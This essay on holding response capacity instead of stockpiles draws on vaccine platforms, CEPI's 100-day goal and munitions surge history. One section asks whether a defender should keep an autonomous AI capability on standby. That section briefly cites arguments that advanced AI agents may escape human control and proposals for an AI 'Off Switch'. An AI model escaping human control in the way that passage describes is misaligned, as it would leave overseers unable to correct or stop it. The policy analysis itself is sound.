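# Holding response capacity instead of stockpiles: what vaccine platforms and munitions lines teach about a standby AI capability

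## What it means to hold response capacity instead of a stockpile

A government that expects an emergency can buy the goods it will need in advance and store them, as it does with oil and grain reserves. These stored goods are a *stockpile*. It can instead store little and keep the ability to make or field the goods quickly once the emergency begins. That ability is *response capacity*. It consists of factories, trained people, tested designs and suppliers who are still in business, so it is harder to inspect than a warehouse.

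A household that sometimes has to feed a crowd at short notice can keep ten loaves in the freezer, which is a stockpile. The bread is ready as soon as it thaws, but there are only ten loaves, and they taste worse after some months. Or the household can keep flour, an oven and a live sourdough starter, which is response capacity. It can then bake as much bread as the guests will eat, in whatever shape they want, but the first loaf comes out the next day. That wait is the *lead time*, the time from the decision to act until the first usable unit arrives. A careful baker also freezes two or three loaves to feed the guests in the meantime. Those loaves are a *bridging stock*, enough to cover demand until production catches up.

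A *warm line* is a production line that still turns out units at a low rate, while a *cold line* has stopped. A baker who stopped two years ago, for example, still has the oven, but the sourdough starter is dead and the recipe half forgotten. The *minimum sustaining rate* is the lowest output at which a line keeps its workers, suppliers and equipment in working order. Cancian (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, quotes US Defense Department budget guidance that defines this rate in three ways: the rate that keeps lines open and suppliers responsive, the quantity that avoids the cost of restarting after a break, or the quantity a contractor will make at a reasonable price. These definitions can give different numbers, since a contractor might accept an order too small to keep a distant subcontractor in business.

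Planners often blur two ways of raising output in an emergency. A *surge* is a temporary rise in production that leaves the civilian economy alone, as when a baker runs the same oven through the night. *Mobilization* is the conversion of civilian industry to emergency production, as when a pizzeria switches from pizza to bread. Bryce Loidolt of the US National Defense University, who makes this distinction, complains that surge gets much less attention than either peacetime efficiency or the mobilization of the Second World War (Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*).

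Mobilization can produce far more, but it is slow. According to Cancian, American industry began to expand in 1938, and five years passed before US forces could meet German and Japanese forces on equal terms. He doubts that a future war would come with so much warning. A surge can start sooner, but decisions made before the crisis limit it. The surge rate in Pentagon budget documents is the most a contractor can make with tooling that already exists or is on order. Sometimes that means going from one shift a day to three, but often some part of the plant cannot keep up and output rises by much less.

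### Why anyone would prefer capacity

Stored goods age in several ways. Some expire. Others still work but fall behind the threats they have to face, or can't be repaired because their parts are no longer made. The parts problem is severe for missile electronics because many of the chips come from the commercial market, where a part's product life is much shorter than the weapon's. Manufacturers sometimes respond with a "lifetime buy", one last purchase large enough for all future production, but Loidolt notes that this is expensive and fails for parts with a limited shelf life.

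A country with a full stockpile can also fail to notice that it has lost the means to replenish it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US stocks of the Stinger anti-aircraft missile were full and in good repair, but the United States had not bought a new one in 18 years.

The stronger reason to hold capacity instead of a stockpile is that you can't stock something until you know what it is. Nobody can store a vaccine for a virus that no one has seen yet. Some of the work on such a vaccine can happen early, but the part specific to the pathogen has to wait until the pathogen appears. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) makes a similar argument about how the US government could bring in technical experts during an AI-related security crisis. Because nobody knows which kind of crisis will come, it recommends flexible capacity instead of preparations for fixed scenarios.

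Capacity has its own drawbacks. Idle plant is expensive to keep, which is the main reason industry gets rid of it. Capacity can also lapse unnoticed. An inspector can find expired goods by reading the labels, but the loss of the last worker who knows how to assemble a seeker may not come to light until somebody places an order. Capacity is also no help in the first hours or weeks, so a country that holds only capacity has in effect decided to go without until the lead time is over.

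### The 100 Days Mission

The vaccine precedent is a goal set by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) sets out the goal of having vaccines "ready for initial authorisation and manufacturing at scale" within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic pathogen, "when appropriate". The G7 leaders endorsed the goal at their Carbis Bay summit in 2021, and the G20 leaders did so in Rome the same year. COVID-19 prompted the goal, because the first vaccine against it took 326 days, a record for speed, and by then the world had counted about 1.6 million deaths.

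CEPI's 100-day goal covers only the time from recognising a pathogen to initial authorisation of a vaccine. If an outbreak spreads unnoticed for two months, those months do not count, which is why CEPI couples the goal with better disease surveillance. CEPI uses "initial authorisation" to mean emergency approval for the people at highest risk, with trials continuing and wider approval to follow. A hundred days is therefore the lead time to the first usable doses. Vaccinating a population takes longer, and how much longer depends on the factories.

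CEPI's plan is an example of response capacity because its 100-day reaction stage depends on a readiness stage that comes before any outbreak. A roll-out stage follows the reaction stage. The preparations include a network of "warm" manufacturing facilities, with capacity reserved in advance, that could be activated within days.

The mission does not yet have a record of success. CEPI called the goal aspirational in 2022 and attached conditions, above all that safety risks be worked through before a pandemic. On its current web page, *The 100 Days Mission*, CEPI is still trying to move the mission "towards an operational reality" in its next five-year strategy. The precedent is useful for its reasoning about what takes time, but it does not yet provide evidence that the reasoning holds in a pandemic.

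### Munitions since the Korean War

Fighting in Korea strained American supplies of mortars, hand grenades and howitzers. In 1952 the US Army ordered its units there to ration ammunition to "bridge the gap between the decreasing stockpile and new production", in the words of an official history. The bridging stock was running short, and soldiers had to fire less to make up the difference. Congress had already passed the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put national security orders ahead of others and allocate resources in an emergency.

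Large defence budgets followed, and Cancian credits them with keeping the industry at a high level of readiness through the Cold War. But a large, busy industry can still have little room to speed up, and a 1982 Pentagon exercise gives reason to doubt how deep this readiness went. The exercise, Proud Saber 83, tested mobilization procedures. The declassified analysis, quoted by Loidolt, concluded that a six-month surge "would yield only a negligible increase in production", because some components took too long to get, specialised equipment was short, and single subcontractors made the parts that limited the pace of production.

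After the Cold War even that margin shrank. The US defence budget fell by 40 per cent, and with official encouragement 15 firms merged into four. The remaining firms cut spare capacity because no customer was paying for it. Shortages came back with each campaign. During the Kosovo air war of 1999, the military ran low on cruise missiles and converted some of its nuclear ones to carry conventional warheads.

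In 2020, Cancian compared inventories with production rates across major US weapons programmes and found that replacing the inventory at surge rates would take 8.7 years on average. This figure is rough because it covers ships and aircraft as well as munitions and rests on budget data in which he found many errors. It is clearer that replacement would have taken longer at 2020 production rates than at 1999 rates.

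After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Congress voted money within months and officials signed contracts quickly. Production sped up on some missile lines but barely increased on others, and Loidolt attributes the difference to what the Army had been buying before 2022.

### The question for AI

Consider a defender, such as the team that protects a power grid from cyberattack. It uses *bounded AI tools*, which answer or analyse on request and take no extended action of their own. It has decided against an *autonomous AI agent*, which pursues a goal through many actions without anyone approving each one.

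Among the systems covered in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), all of the offensive ones and 85.7 per cent of the defensive ones could execute actions with some autonomy. They differ more in what they are allowed to do. Defensive systems mostly handle alerts or run predefined fixes, while offensive systems more often chain steps into a complete attack. Developers deliberately limit the defensive systems for safety and accountability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more broadly that advanced agents may escape human control, so developers should instead build a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which could also act as a check on other AI systems.

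A defender that accepts the case for bounded tools may still worry that they will one day fall short, perhaps against an attacker willing to use autonomous ones. It might then want a *standby AI capability*, an autonomous capability kept ready for use but not deployed. This way, the defender runs the risks of autonomy only if it has to. But the reserve may take too long to start. If it needs three months, it can't help against an attack that is over in a weekend.

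*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the same kind of argument about rival states. Two countries can both gain by holding back on AI, but the agreement lasts only while each would still have time to answer a secret advance by the other. That time shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies, because computing power keeps growing and a cheat would reach the frontier where the countries paused sooner. If a defender's reserve works similarly, a start time that is fast enough one year could be too slow two years later, even if the reserve hasn't changed.

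As of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a design for a standby AI capability, though several proposals cover part of one. The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) set out a reserve of computing power that the government could activate in a national crisis, modelled on a consortium that had lent supercomputers to COVID-19 research. A pilot office now aims to provide standby infrastructure with access rules approved beforehand, according to NITRD, the federal programme for computing research. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked congressional leaders in May 2026 for a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (Lehane (2026)). OpenAI sells the models that would run on that supply, so his urgency deserves some scepticism. His observation that models improve within months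 while new computing capacity takes much longer is still plausible, and missile buyers face similar delays. For staffing, LawAI proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already hold security clearances, plus contracts signed in advance that the government can activate at once.

Autonomy is already held ready in a narrow form. The Phalanx gun on warships has an automatic mode that an operator can switch on when too many missiles are coming in, letting the algorithm find and hit them, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. This mode is available immediately only because the gun is already installed and does one job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US defence officials have said that if the country's competitors develop lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention,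 it may be compelled to do the same. That statement gives a condition under which development might begin, but no lead time.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to prepare the opposite kind of capacity, an "Off Switch" made up of the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting dangerous AI development. Like a standby capability, it would be prepared in advance for a decision that may never come.

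*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) comes closest to the vaccine comparison. It calls for a cyber defence equivalent of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that such access only gives defenders more time. The model, like the flour in the bread example, still has to be turned into something usable, in this case tools that a hospital or water utility can run, and the staff need know-how for supervising those tools that "does not appear overnight".

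But they want those tools in use soon, and most current advice agrees. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence, as Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges AI defences that watch constantly. This advice reflects a serious objection to holding a reserve, which is that if autonomous defence works, running it every day would expose its faults and keep it ready. A defender who holds it back must believe that running it in ordinary times is more dangerous than starting late, and must find a way to stay in practice with a system that it does not use.

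Without a published design or a case to study, any advice on holding a standby AI capability is inferred from vaccines and munitions, and the analogy is imperfect in at least one way. Copying a trained model takes almost no time, so the model looks more like a stockpiled product than a factory. The computing power, staff and permission to act look more like the factory.

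## Setting the response time and working out how much stock is still needed

A planner who builds response capacity has to set two deadlines. The *first-unit deadline* is the day by which one usable unit must exist. The *full-supply deadline* is the day by which enough units must exist for everyone who needs one. CEPI's 100-day target is a first-unit deadline, since it ends at initial authorisation.

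The two days were far apart during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, vaccination rates were still below 50 per cent worldwide and below 8 per cent in Africa, according to Glennerster, Che and colleagues in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*. They attribute this mainly to short supply. People in poorer countries were less hesitant about vaccines than people in rich ones, and many poorer countries quickly set up mobile clinics to give the doses they had.

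The Center for Global Development's *Assessing Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity* starts from the point that designing a vaccine quickly doesn't ensure the world can make enough of it. The think tank found that health agencies don't agree on what capacity means. Some count the theoretical maximum, some last year's output, and others installed equipment or the rate at which plants can fill vials. Shafira and McDonnell (2025) therefore ask for shared measures in the paper behind that post, *What We Know (and Don't Know) About Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*. Until those exist, it is safest to state a full-supply deadline as a number of units delivered by a date, because "capacity for a billion doses" could mean several things.

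The number of units needed depends on the good. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) points out that vaccinating a small share of the population, such as health workers and the elderly, can bring much of the health benefit, but that the economy may not fully recover until most people are vaccinated. A vaccine planner might therefore add an earlier deadline for the priority groups. But a single artillery shell is nearly worthless, so an army cares almost entirely about full supply.

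### Filling the gap until output catches up

To size the bridging stock, the planner adds up the shortfall of output against demand, month by month:

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (D_t - Q_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is demand in month $t$, $Q_t$ is output in that month, and $T$ is the month when output catches up with demand or the emergency ends, whichever comes first.

In a hypothetical emergency that uses 100 units a month, a nearly idle line makes 20 a month, so it falls 80 short. The line needs six months to hire workers and order parts before output starts to rise, which uses up 6 × 80 = 480 units of stock. Output then climbs evenly to 100 over the next 24 months. The shortfall shrinks from 80 to nothing, so it averages 40 and uses up another 24 × 40 = 960 units. The planner therefore needs 1,440 units in stock when the emergency begins.

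A warm line might already make 50 units a month. If its output starts to climb at once and reaches 100 after 12 months, the monthly shortfall averages 25 and the planner needs only 12 × 25 = 300 units in stock.

If holding a unit costs 10 per cent of its price each year, counting storage, spoilage and the money tied up in it, the larger stock costs 144 unit prices a year and the smaller one costs 30. The warm line is therefore worth up to 114 unit prices a year more than the nearly idle one.

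The warm line makes 360 more units than the nearly idle one in every peacetime year, and somebody has to pay for them. If the army fires them in training, or an ally buys them at full price, the extra output costs nothing. If nobody wants them, the planner spends the price of 360 units to save the price of 114. The warm line breaks even when the extra units are worth about 68 per cent of their price to whoever receives them.

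The length of the emergency also matters. If it ends after six months, the nearly idle line needs a stock of 480 units and the warm line needs 225, so the warm line saves 255 units instead of 1,140.

A wrong demand forecast does more damage. If the emergency uses 150 units a month instead of 100, the stock of 1,440 runs out in the twelfth month, while the stock of 300, even with its faster line, runs out in the fourth. Both plans have supplied 3,000 units by month 30, so the total shortage is the same. If the early months decide the outcome, holding some stock beyond the formula's answer is a sensible precaution.

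Production rarely rises evenly. After the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, Raytheon made 120 guided weapons in August and 50 in September, then 150, 250, 330 and, in January, 420, according to Libicki's *Industrial Strength Defense* (US National Defense University, 1988). This was a very fast surge, helped by extra parts from the Pentagon. But if forces had used 420 weapons a month from August, they would still have needed a bridging stock of 1,200, almost three months' use.

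Roderick Vawter, a historian of mobilization, concluded in 1983 that in a major war the US Army's reserves would run out before the factories assigned to it could make enough. Acquisition Talk's *Lessons in mobilization* (2022) quotes this conclusion and adds that it probably still holds. Vawter identified two faults, reserves that were too small and an industrial base that was too small and too slow. Fixing either one would shrink the shortfall.

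Using supplies more sparingly also reduces the stock needed. Libicki describes forces that hold their fire until a target is closer or better identified, though they lose opportunities and put their own ships and aircraft in more danger. For vaccines, Castillo and colleagues proposed testing lower doses and a longer wait before the second dose. If the medical evidence supported these changes, they would raise supply much as a new factory would, but sooner.

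### When delay compounds

The formula assumes that production does not affect demand, which is roughly true of shells. If the nearly idle line takes one month longer to start increasing output, the planner needs 80 more units. In an epidemic, unvaccinated people can infect others, so a late start also makes the emergency larger.

While cases double every $d$ days, a delay of $x$ days multiplies them by $2^{x/d}$. If 1,000 cases double every week, a four-week delay raises the number to 16,000, and an eight-week delay raises it to 256,000. Growth eventually slows as people change their behaviour or become immune, but a month's delay near the start can still do far more harm than losing a month's worth of doses.

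CEPI's *What will it take?* (2022) applies this reasoning to COVID-19. The virus's genetic sequence became public on 11 January 2020. A vaccine 100 days later would have arrived in April, when the world had counted just over 2 million cases. The actual vaccine arrived in December, after almost 70 million cases. The cumulative count doubled about five times in the 226 days between those dates.

The outbreak was much smaller in April, so a limited supply of doses could have done much more then. But a vaccine authorised in April would not have prevented all of the other 68 million cases, because there would have been few doses at first and people would have kept infecting each other while factories increased production. The counts also include only the cases that tests found. Testing was scarce in April 2020, so the true number was higher and the growth after it was probably less than 35-fold.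 No one knows how long governments would have kept their restrictions once they expected a vaccine.

CEPI's claim is more careful than one based on the two numbers alone. It expects a 100-day vaccine to give the world a "fighting chance" if it is combined with better surveillance, testing, contact tracing and social distancing. In an epidemic, those measures take the place of a bridging stock, because slowing the spread is the only way to narrow the gap until doses arrive.

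### What earlier vaccine capacity is worth

In March 2021, Castillo and colleagues tried to estimate how much speed was worth. They defined a unit of capacity as the investment needed to deliver one course of an approved vaccine per year, including ingredients, transport and medical staff as well as the factory. They assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for damage to health and schooling. They then calculated how much harm different levels of capacity would avert over 24 months, with half of the capacity starting in January 2021 and half in April.

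| Annual capacity (billion courses) | Benefit ($ trillion) | Months until 70% of the world is vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 14.4 |

Each additional billion courses of capacity is worth less than the one before. Going from one billion to two adds $4.5 trillion in benefits, while going from four to five adds $0.9 trillion. The benefit would also have been $1.3 trillion higher if all 3 billion courses of capacity had been ready in January. A fourth billion was worth $989 billion if it came online in April and $576 billion if it came online in July, so a three-month delay reduced its value by about two-fifths.

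These estimates depend heavily on the assumed monthly harm. Counting only lost output halves the estimated benefit of 3 billion courses to $8.7 trillion. That is still about $2,900 per course, when producers were charging between $6 and $40. The conclusion that the world had built too little capacity therefore holds even if the model has large errors.

Manufacturers had little reason to close the gap on their own. They usually build commercial-scale plants only after a vaccine has proved safe and effective, which delays mass vaccination until at least six months after approval. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) agree in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* that firms are unlikely to build enough capacity soon enough. For that reason, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) propose in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that buyers fund factories directly and carry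 most of the risk that a vaccine fails.

In March 2021 the pandemic was already under way, but a government that holds capacity between pandemics has to allow for years without one. Glennerster and colleagues estimate the expected loss from pandemics at about $700 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from deaths. They cite a forecast that a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 will occur at least once every 50 years, or a chance of about 2 per cent a year.

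Combining that chance with the 2021 model gives a rough value for standing capacity. If factories held in advance made half of a 3-billion-course capacity available three months sooner, the gain would be $1.3 trillion. Multiplying that by the 2 per cent chance gives $26 billion in an average year, or about $17 for each course of annual capacity held. The true value could be higher, because building factories only after approval would cause a delay longer than three months. It could also be far lower if the standing factories were unsuitable for the new vaccine.

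### Stock against surge in defence

Libicki asked a similar question about missiles. A defence ministry can buy finished missiles, which are available on the first day of a war, or it can buy tooling, test equipment and parts, which let industry deliver more missiles some months later. The choice depends on how much cheaper the later missiles are to secure and how much less they are worth.

He starts with the chance that the war is still going on when the missiles arrive. If a war big enough to empty the stores has less than an even chance of lasting six months, then on that basis a missile that takes six months to reach the front is worth at most half as much as one in store. It is worth less if the early battles decide the war, or if the aircraft meant to fire it are gone by then. It is worth more if the enemy has found a way to defeat the stored version and the factory has redesigned it.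 Late missiles can also keep their value after a ceasefire, when both sides have empty stores and may be tempted to start fighting again.

Libicki reports a US Navy study of ten guided weapons, which found that preparing industry to triple its output within six months would cost $550 million. Over the first 15 months of a war, the prepared factories would make $5.5 billion more in weapons than unprepared factories working at full capacity. For the Mk-46 torpedo, $6 million would buy either 40 finished torpedoes or the ability to make 1,600 more. Libicki concludes that preparation is the better buy if a weapon delivered between months six and 15 is worth at least a tenth as much as one already in stock.

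That threshold leaves out the cost of making the weapons, since the $550 million pays only for the ability to make them. Libicki accepts this, because the government has to pay the production bill only if the war comes, and he notes that buying outright is cheaper when war is nearly certain. To include the bill, let $k$ be the cost of preparation as a share of the weapon's price, $p$ the chance that the emergency comes, $m$ the emergency price divided by the normal price, and $v$ the value of a late unit compared with one in store. Leaving aside the cost of storage, preparation gives more value for the expected spending when

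$$v > k + p\,m$$

With $k = 0.1$ and no price rise, standby capacity matches buying outright only if a late missile keeps 15 per cent of its value when the chance of war is 5 per cent, 60 per cent when the chance is 50 per cent, and all of it when the chance is 90 per cent. In the last case, buying outright is better unless the new missile is better than the stored one.

The least reliable number here is $k$. An earlier study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, found that a dollar of preparation yielded only $1.60 of extra weapons, not $10. Much of the difference comes from the working rules behind each estimate. The earlier study assumed peacetime factories with some additional orders, while the Navy's assumed plants that ran around the clock, pushed commercial work aside and ignored cost. If Libicki is right, a government that buys the tooling but keeps its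 peacetime rules loses most of the benefit.

Parts of the Navy's figure also have weak support. Its researchers verified answers from 64 per cent of the suppliers they asked, and assumed without new evidence that the main contractors could cut their production time to nine weeks. A later study of the Sparrow missile, one of the ten weapons, reached less optimistic conclusions. AEI's *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (2026) warns that peacetime planners still tend to overestimate how well production will surge.

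### Choosing stock, capacity or a mixture

Stockpiling makes sense when the emergency would be over, or lost, before a production line could deliver, and when the goods keep well. Large warships are an extreme case, because they take so long to build that a navy has to fight with the ones it has. Stockpiling also makes sense when the need is almost certain.

Holding capacity is better than stockpiling when nobody can specify the product in advance, as with a vaccine against a new virus, or when the product is likely to go out of date before an emergency comes. In Ukraine, small radio-controlled drones soon lost much of their effectiveness, and both sides switched to versions that resist jamming. CSIS's *Industrial Athleticism* therefore recommends storing enough of such equipment for the first months of a conflict and spending the rest of the money on design and production capacity.

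Most goods fall between these cases and call for a mixture, such as storing the parts that take longest to make and making the rest on demand. For complex missiles, CSIS suggests storing nearly complete weapons without their sensors, so that engineers can choose the sensor once they know the threat. Libicki costed a similar idea for foreign parts that an enemy might cut off. The stock needed for each part is its monthly use multiplied by the number of months a domestic maker would need to replace it. The estimated cost of this stock for the whole US guided-weapon industry was $15 million, when the Pentagon was spending about $5 billion a year on the weapons.

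A plan that combines a stockpile with response capacity should usually build the stockpile first. McLaurin, a US Navy captain who studied air-to-air missiles, recommended raising the stockpile and only then investing in faster production. Libicki's reasoning supports that order. An extra missile would be used in the first weeks of a war if stores were nearly empty, but if they were nearly full it would sit unused until about the time new missiles came off the line.

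The bridging-stock formula then helps determine how much to rely on stock and how much on a faster line. The planner calculates the stock that the existing line would require, adds a margin in case the demand forecast is too low, and lists the ways to make the line faster. Each improvement is worth paying for if it costs less per year than holding the stock it replaces. In the invented example, a measure that costs 60 unit prices a year and cuts the stock by 1,000 units is worth paying for, because holding those units would cost 100. Another measure at the same price cuts the stock by only 300 units, which would cost 30 to hold, so the planner should keep those units in stock instead.

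## Preparing the design in advance: vaccine platforms and prototype vaccines

The part of a vaccine that is specific to the virus has to wait for the outbreak, but developers can settle the other ingredients, the machinery and much of the safety evidence years ahead. This saves more time the smaller the virus-specific part is and the more that experience with one virus applies to the next.

Developers prepare in two ways. A *platform* is a vaccine technology whose manufacturing stays the same while the part specific to the pathogen changes. Developers make a *prototype vaccine* in advance against one member of a virus family, so that they can adapt it to a new relative. A company with a platform knows how to make a vaccine quickly, but without a prototype it may not know what the vaccine should contain.

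### How an mRNA vaccine is made

Vaccines train the immune system on a piece of the pathogen, called the *antigen*. An mRNA vaccine doesn't contain the antigen. It contains messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for building a protein, and the recipient's own cells build the antigen from those instructions. Making one takes seven steps:

1. Scientists read the genetic sequence of the virus and choose a protein on its surface, usually the one it uses to enter cells.
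2. They write an RNA sequence that codes for this protein, and add standard stretches at both ends that help cells read it.
3. They make a DNA template of the sequence, usually by growing it in bacteria, and purify it.
4. An enzyme in a tank reads the template and assembles mRNA from chemical building blocks. This takes hours.
5. Technicians remove the leftover DNA, the enzyme and any faulty RNA.
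6. They mix the mRNA with fats, which form tiny particles around it. The particles protect the mRNA and carry it into cells.
7. They filter the liquid, fill the vials and test each batch for identity, purity, strength and sterility.

When the target changes, only steps 1 and 2 need new thinking. The later steps use the same equipment and ingredients, because two mRNA molecules that code for different proteins are chemically very similar. However, developers must adapt the tests for identity and strength each time to recognise the new antigen, and engineers may need to adjust the process if the new sequence gives a poor yield.

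The time saved can still be large. BioNTech, the German company that developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer, already had a small plant for experimental cancer treatments. According to CEPI, it adapted the plant to make its first trial batches of the vaccine within a week, which would typically take several months.

### Platforms that depend on living cells

A *viral-vector vaccine* uses a harmless virus as a carrier. Developers insert the gene for the antigen into the carrier, which delivers it to the recipient's cells, and those cells build the antigen. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine works this way. Swapping the gene is fairly quick, but manufacturers have to grow the carrier inside living cells, which are harder to control than a chemical reaction. Some inserted genes also make the carrier grow badly. People previously exposed to the carrier virus may have antibodies that destroy it before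 it delivers the gene.

A *protein vaccine* contains the antigen itself. Engineered cells produce the protein in a tank, and the manufacturer purifies it and usually adds an *adjuvant*, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Proteins differ from one another much more than mRNA molecules do, so a manufacturer has to work out how to produce, purify and stabilise each new one. But protein vaccines usually keep in an ordinary refrigerator, while the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 needed freezers.

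This suggests that mRNA should be fastest, which the record from 2020 only partly supports. The Chinese company CanSino began human trials of a viral-vector vaccine on 16 March, the same day Moderna began trials of its mRNA vaccine. Johnson & Johnson, also using a viral vector, started four months later. Platform choice therefore explains only part of a developer's speed.

No platform suits every virus either. CEPI now rates platforms on six criteria, including how easily developers can adapt them and how familiar regulators are with them. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) draws on those ratings to argue for a varied set of platforms. The Secretariat, an independent body that tracks progress towards the 100-day goal, adds that the most advanced platforms are sometimes hard to use in poorer countries because of their cold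 storage, dosing or supply chain requirements. Many vaccines that would avoid these problems have not yet reached human trials.

### Prototype vaccines and the virus families

A platform can deliver many proteins, but researchers still have to choose the right one and get it into the right shape. Decades of work on HIV have not produced a vaccine, and CEPI warns that some future pandemic viruses may also be hard to target.

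The coronaviruses were easier, partly because researchers had studied them before 2020. These viruses enter human cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process. Antibodies generally protect best when they recognise the spike in its earlier shape, but a spike made on its own tends to change too soon. Researchers working on SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), two earlier coronavirus diseases, had learned to keep the spike in its earlier shape with a small alteration. When the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus appeared, vaccine designers could apply the same alteration.

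By developing a prototype vaccine thoroughly before an outbreak, developers learn which protein to use, what dose produces a response, which laboratory tests measure that response and what side effects people have. When a related virus appears, they can use the prototype unchanged if immunity to one virus also protects against the other. Otherwise they put the new virus's sequence into the same design.

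Vaccine developers can also reuse some of the safety evidence. If a company has already given people several vaccines built on one platform, it knows which side effects come from the platform itself. It could then begin human trials while animal toxicity studies are still running, or skip some of those studies. Regulators already accept a version of this reasoning for seasonal flu vaccines, which manufacturers update without repeating large trials.

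This approach is feasible only because viruses come in families. Nobody can list every virus that might one day infect people, but CEPI counts fewer than 30 virus families known to cause human disease. Building a library with one prototype for each family would be an expensive but finite task, requiring fewer than 30 development programmes.

One prototype per family is the minimum, however. CEPI concedes that scientists have a limited ability to extrapolate even between variants of the same virus, as the COVID-19 variants that partly escaped immunity showed. If, for illustration, each of 30 families needed three prototypes, and each prototype needed versions on two platforms, the library would hold 180 vaccines. Planners can shrink the task by starting with the most dangerous families, and the Secretariat's scorecard covers 13 pathogens from 11 families. But the library would then have no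 prototype for a virus from a neglected family.

Most prototypes will also lack the best evidence, because few people catch the viruses they target. Developers can show that such a vaccine is safe and produces antibodies, but they often can't show that it prevents disease until an outbreak causes enough cases.

### What the COVID-19 timeline shows

For the 2022 study, CEPI and the consultancy McKinsey reconstructed the development of ten COVID-19 vaccines. They counted the days from when the genetic sequence became public until a regulator with strict standards authorised the vaccine or the World Health Organization (WHO) listed it for emergency use. The slowest vaccine took 706 days, more than twice as long as the record-setting first one. The table shows six of the ten, with days calculated from the dates in the study.

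| Developer | Platform | First human trial (day) | Start of efficacy trial (day) | Authorisation or WHO listing (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 103 | 198 | 326 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 65 | 198 | 342 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 103 | 138 | 354 |
| CanSino | Viral vector | 65 | 248 | 436 |
| Sinopharm | Inactivated virus | 92 | 186 | 482 |
| Novavax | Protein | 135 | 257 | 706 |

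An efficacy trial, or Phase III trial, compares how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine. Sinopharm's vaccine uses the whole virus, killed so that it can't cause infection.

Moderna designed its vaccine and produced the first batch in 42 days, about an eighth of the 342 days it needed for authorisation. CEPI puts the company's first human trial at day 63, although the dates in the study's table give day 65. Trials and reviews took up most of the remaining time.

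The 42 days also leave out years of earlier work. In 2016 a US government agency awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop an mRNA vaccine against Zika. When COVID-19 arrived, the company already had toxicity results and monkey data from its research on MERS, Zika and other viruses. Similarly, CEPI had committed up to $19 million to develop vaccines against MERS, Nipah and Lassa fever using the viral-vector platform later used for the AstraZeneca vaccine. None of this work produced a licensed vaccine against its original targets in time for the pandemic, so a funder who judged it by those targets might have called it a failure.

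Development times also depend on which authorisation is counted. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine on day 193 based on safety and immune-response data, a week after its efficacy trial began. WHO listed the same vaccine on day 482. India authorised Bharat Biotech's vaccine on day 357, but WHO did not list it until day 662. Some of the gap between the fastest and slowest vaccines therefore comes from the regulators and the evidence they wanted, so the 706 days for Novavax should not be taken as the time protein vaccines inherently need.

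It is hard to know how much the earlier research sped up the first COVID-19 vaccines, because several other conditions helped at the same time. CEPI found that developers completed these vaccines five to ten times faster than four older vaccines used for comparison. Most of this difference came after the design stage. Efficacy trials took about four months instead of 26 to 48, and regulatory review took less than one month instead of 12. A Wellcome Trust study that CEPI cites attributes the speed to earlier research, but also to political will, unprecedented funding and flexible regulators. The virus was also spreading widely, which helps an efficacy trial accumulate cases.

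### How CEPI gets from 326 days to 250, and then to 100

CEPI first asked how fast a developer could produce a vaccine by copying the best practice at each stage of the COVID-19 effort. Work before human trials would take 5–7 weeks instead of 9–14, early human trials 13–15 instead of 13–19, the efficacy trial 15 instead of 16, and the final review three instead of five. The total is 36 to 40 weeks, or 252 to 280 days, and CEPI gives a rounder estimate of 250 to 300 days.

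At the slow end this is only 8 per cent faster than Pfizer-BioNTech. It also assumes that developers have experience with a related virus, that a suitable platform exists and that they can make enough vaccine for the trials. A vaccine for a completely unfamiliar virus would probably take longer.

The efficacy trial alone would take 105 days under this schedule, so preparing other steps in advance could not meet the 100-day goal while regulators required the trial before the first authorisation. CEPI proposes basing the initial authorisation, which covers only the people at highest risk, on a good immune response instead of the trial's results.

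The resulting schedule has three stages:

- About five weeks to adapt a prototype, make the first batches and prepare the laboratory tests. With a suitable prototype, the design itself might take two days.
- About eight weeks to test the vaccine in a growing group of volunteers.
- About one week for regulators to complete a review that they have been conducting throughout.

These 14 weeks come to 98 days. Elsewhere in the study, CEPI divides the same period into 30, 60 and 10 days.

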